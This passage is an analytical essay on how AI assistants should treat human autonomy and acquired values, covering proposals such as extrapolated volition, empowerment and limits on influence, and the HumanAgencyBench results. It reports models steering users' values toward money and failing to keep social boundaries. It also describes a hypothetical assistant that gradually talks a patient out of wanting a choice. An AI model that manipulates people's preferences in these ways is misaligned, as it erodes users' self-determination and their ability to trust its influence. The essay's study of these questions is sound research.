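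The assumption that the assistant chooses no better than she does matters even more. Suppose it can find a hospital worth 10 points more than the one she would pick. Then leaving the choice to her makes her 12 points worse off if choosing is only a means and 6 if it is an end. Maximising results doesn't leave her worse off overall in either case, because the better hospital more than makes up for losing the choice. But the assistant can often tell her which hospital is better and let her choose, so she gets both. The two conflict only when she wouldn't take the advice or there is no time to give it.

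The table also assumes that we can subtract the worth of a choice from the worth of a hospital. Someone who regards the decision as hers by right may refuse to trade it for any number of points. Letting each person decide how much to delegate isn't neutral between cultures either, because, like Ammann's criterion, it assumes that self-determination is valuable.

### What to do with taught values

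Several people have proposed more general targets for AI, and the proposals treat acquired values very differently. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, proposed coherent extrapolated volition, in which an AI would predict what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster", and if they were more like the people they wish they were and had grown up further together. The AI would then act on the wishes that converged.

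A taught value counts under this proposal if it would survive the process. The patient would probably lose whatever part of her wish depends on false beliefs about doctors and might keep the rest. But people who had grown up further together would have had a different upbringing, and much of what distinguishes one culture from another might not survive that. Nobody knows whether people's wishes would converge, and Yudkowsky reportedly considered the proposal obsolete soon after he published it. Kazeev and Phan add that the standard is still what people would want, so the AI would tell kind lies if idealised people approved of them.

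As a firmer starting point, Dearnaley would have AIs learn what people have evolved to want, which he thinks includes flowers, parks, mild temperatures, honesty and freedom within certain limits. He doesn't expect this to settle everything, because evolved values give only a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs of outcomes and leaves others unranked. They clearly rank human survival above extinction, but they leave societies room to balance individual rights against group cohesion in different ways.

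Dearnaley's definition of the target mostly leaves out acquired values, though he doesn't dismiss them. A nun's religious devotion wouldn't be part of it, although the general liking for freedom that protects her vow might be. Engineers still have to tell the AI what to do when evolved values don't settle a question, and those unsettled questions include the values that matter most to many people.

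Readers of Dearnaley's post objected that people have also evolved to seek dominance and favour their own tribe, traits that would be dangerous in an AI. He replied that he means only the values nearly everyone shares, and that in a world with nuclear weapons it makes sense to treat the whole species as the tribe. But one reader pointed out that concern for all humanity is a late and unusual development. If that is right, Dearnaley's proposal depends heavily on an acquired value, even though it is based on evolved ones.

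Another reader thought the proposal continued Yudkowsky's instead of replacing it, since someone must still work out what evolved values imply in situations our ancestors never faced. Dearnaley largely agreed. People evolved to love sugar, but many don't want to die of diabetes, and he considers the ability to overrule such tastes on reflection an evolved value too. Where evolved desires no longer suit modern life and there is no easy fix, he would have AIs talk with people about what those people would want if they knew more.

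Kazeev and Phan sort values by content instead of origin. They argue against training AI to match people's combined preferences because many common preferences do harm. In surveys of Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt, about nine in ten people said getting a job through personal connections is common. Kazeev and Phan consider favouritism a sensible response to corrupt institutions, much like an adaptive preference, but an AI that helped everyone practise it would help keep those institutions corrupt.

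One proposal is that an AI should try to solve the user's actual problem within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Within those limits, it can adapt to local values, such as how much people rely on family in old age. It would write a persuasive sales pitch but not invent a customer's testimonial. Some object that this minimum standard is itself a product of Western culture. The proposal's proponents reply that each part is judged by something other than popularity. Accuracy, for example, is judged against the facts.

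However, Kazeev and Phan's standard seems weaker than their examples require. One example is the belief, held by about 30% of adults worldwide, that raising a child properly requires physical punishment. Smacking is legal in more than 130 jurisdictions, and an AI could advise on it accurately and honestly. They could reply that the advice would be incompetent because smacking harms children. But they also say that the user's goal determines which results count, and a parent whose goal is obedience may not count that harm. To rule out such advice, they would need to add another value, such as the child's welfare, and defend it directly.

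The same gap affects autonomy. If the patient says that choosing matters to her, a competent assistant takes that into account. But if her only goal is a healed hip, nothing in the standard protects her choice, though the honesty rule would stop the assistant from misleading her about it.

### Protecting options and limiting influence

An AI could also preserve people's power to act without knowing what they want. In 2005 Alexander Klyubin and colleagues proposed a measure called empowerment, which is the greatest amount of information that an agent's actions could carry about what happens next. If someone can reliably bring about any one of *n* different outcomes, it is:

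empowerment = log₂ *n* bits

A patient who can pick any of ten hospitals has about 3.3 bits. If every button on her screen books the same hospital, she has zero bits. The measure treats innate and acquired goals alike because it ignores goals, so it has the same problem as Hurka's argument about the number of options. It gives a choice among forty kinds of toothpaste 5.3 bits and a student's choice between medicine and law only one. Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) instead measure power by how well an agent could achieve many different goals. This can give the student's choice more weight, but only if someone first decides which goals to count.

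An AI that always maximised people's options would also discourage them from taking vows or having children, since both close off options. Kanwal and Tran therefore give empowerment a smaller role. The less sure a system is about what someone wants, the more it should favour keeping her options open, including her ability to change her beliefs and values.

This is one of five limits they propose on how AI systems may influence people. A system should also avoid setting a person's short-term wants against her deeper values, avoid making her factual beliefs less accurate, and leave her with a life she endorses when she looks back. Finally, it should not change her preferences too much. To measure this, they compare her expected preferences with the assistant, θ, to those she would have had under some baseline, θ₀, such as little or no intervention:

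gap at time *t* = distance between θ(*t*) and θ₀(*t*)

Both the gap at any one time and the sum of the gaps must stay below set limits. Suppose the patient's wish to choose would have stayed at 7 out of 10 without the assistant, but with it falls to 6, 5 and 4 over three months. The gaps are 1, 2 and 3, which add up to 6, so a limit of 5 on the total would rule this assistant out. Kanwal and Tran describe the limit on each gap as a limit on the speed of change, but as written, it restricts how far she has moved from the baseline, not how quickly.

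None of this depends on whether a value is innate or acquired, which is an advantage because nobody knows. The main difficulty is that nobody can observe the baseline, which is what the patient would have wanted without the assistant. The baseline may also be bad. If she would otherwise have stayed addicted to painkillers, keeping her close to it doesn't help her, and Kanwal and Tran accept that some harmful patterns may call for intervention. The rule about looking back also has a weakness, because it uses the preferences she has at the end. An assistant that talked her out of wanting a say and left her content would satisfy that rule and violate only the limit on total influence.

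Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, worry about the opposite danger, that an assistant might keep people's values from changing. Their model follows a user's values, *V*, the assistant's picture of those values, *M*, and the values that would best suit current social conditions, *E*. Leaving out other people's influence, the values change at each step as follows:

change in *V* = *α*(*M* − *V*) + *w*(*E* − *V*)

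change in *M* = *λ*(*V* − *M*)

Here *α* is how strongly the assistant influences the user, *w* is how fast the user learns from society, and *λ* is how fast the assistant updates its picture of her. If conditions change at a steady rate, the user eventually trails behind by a fixed amount:

steps behind = (*α* + *λ*) ÷ (*λw*)

With the simulations' default settings (*α* and *λ* at 0.1 and *w* at 0.05), the user is 40 steps behind, compared with 20 without the assistant's influence. Raising *λ* to 1, so that the assistant updates at once, reduces the lag to 22. She may not notice the lag, because *α* doesn't affect how well the assistant's picture of her values matches them, so she keeps trusting an assistant that is as out of date as she is. Simulated users under stronger influence also took longer to recover from a sudden change in conditions.

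Tomašev and colleagues prove that more influence from the assistant always makes the user worse off in the version of their model where conditions change steadily. But they assume that the assistant can only pull her towards her own past. An assistant that told her about new conditions could speed up her learning. The model also counts any value that doesn't suit current conditions as a loss. In a society where machines made every decision, a woman who still wanted to choose her own hospital would count as badly adapted. The researchers say that they make no ethical claims and that resisting social change is sometimes morally necessary. So the model gives engineers a reason to keep an assistant's picture of its user up to date, but not to steer her towards whatever values society currently rewards.

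### What developers tell their models

AI companies already have to give their models instructions about autonomy. Anthropic trains its Claude models using *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour the company wants them to have. The January 2026 text, by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, tells Claude to respect people's right to make decisions within their own purview while also caring about their long-term wellbeing. If someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only themselves, Claude should generally favour their autonomy. People may rely on Claude for tasks as long as they would endorse this on reflection, which is close to letting them decide how much to delegate.

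Askell and colleagues give two reasons for respecting people's autonomy. The first is that people who can carry out more of their own projects are often better able to direct their lives. The second is that a society that empowers people on their own terms is likely to be more varied and to spread power more evenly. The argument for deferring to a perfectly informed and caring AI overlooks this second reason. Each person might lose nothing by letting such an AI decide, but if everyone did so, whoever controlled the AI would have enormous power.

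OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, aims to maximise users' autonomy as far as is safe and feasible and describes the assistant as a tool for empowering people. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI's announcement of an earlier version, says that the rules balance users' autonomy with precautions against facilitating harm or abuse. It also endorses intellectual freedom, the idea that AI should help people explore, debate and create without arbitrary restrictions. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says it wants AI that many people can use, understand and help shape, not AI whose benefits or control belong to a few.

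Most of these reasons concern the effects of autonomy, so they would hold even if nobody wanted it for its own sake. They also don't depend on whether the wish for autonomy is innate. But a company that accepted only these reasons would have little to say to a user who asked why the assistant had made a harmless private decision for her without consulting her.

### How models behave

Anthropic itself warns that published instructions don't guarantee behaviour. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 25 models supported human agency, defined as a person's capacity to shape their future willingly by acting in the world. An AI model wrote 500 messages from imaginary users for each of six behaviours. Another model, OpenAI's o3, scored each reply by starting from 10 and deducting points for faults. The table gives the averages as percentages.

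| Desired behaviour | What the imaginary user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid manipulating values | Puts an odd value, such as a love of palindromes, ahead of money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false claim in a detailed paragraph | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without being told the answer | 33.5% |
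| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a relationship, such as becoming a couple | 33.0% |
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |

No company did well on everything. Anthropic's models had the highest scores overall but the lowest for avoiding manipulation, at 25.1%, because they tended to steer users back towards conventional benefits such as money. On important decisions, Anthropic's models averaged 59.5%, OpenAI's 26.1% and xAI's 17.8%. Newer models weren't always better. Several Claude 3.5 models scored about 90% on social boundaries, while the Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%. The newest models in the study were from the generation of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, so all of them date from 2025 or earlier, before Anthropic published its January 2026 constitution.

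The scoring seems reasonably consistent. When 468 people rated 900 of the replies, o3's scores agreed with their average more closely than individual raters' scores agreed with one another. But each test consists of a single message and reply, so it can't detect an assistant that gradually changes what someone wants. Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers not to treat the scores as targets.

In the test on important decisions, the imaginary user explicitly asks the model to decide, often giving a reason such as stress, and the model scores well by declining. Sturgeon and colleagues justify this by saying that one short message is too little to go on, and if so, the scoring makes sense. But with a well-informed assistant, the same rule would mean always leaving the choice to the person, even a patient who would gladly let someone else pick her hospital. To test whether an assistant lets people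 decide how much to delegate, researchers could vary how much each imaginary user wants to hand over and how well the assistant knows her, and have some users change their minds halfway through.
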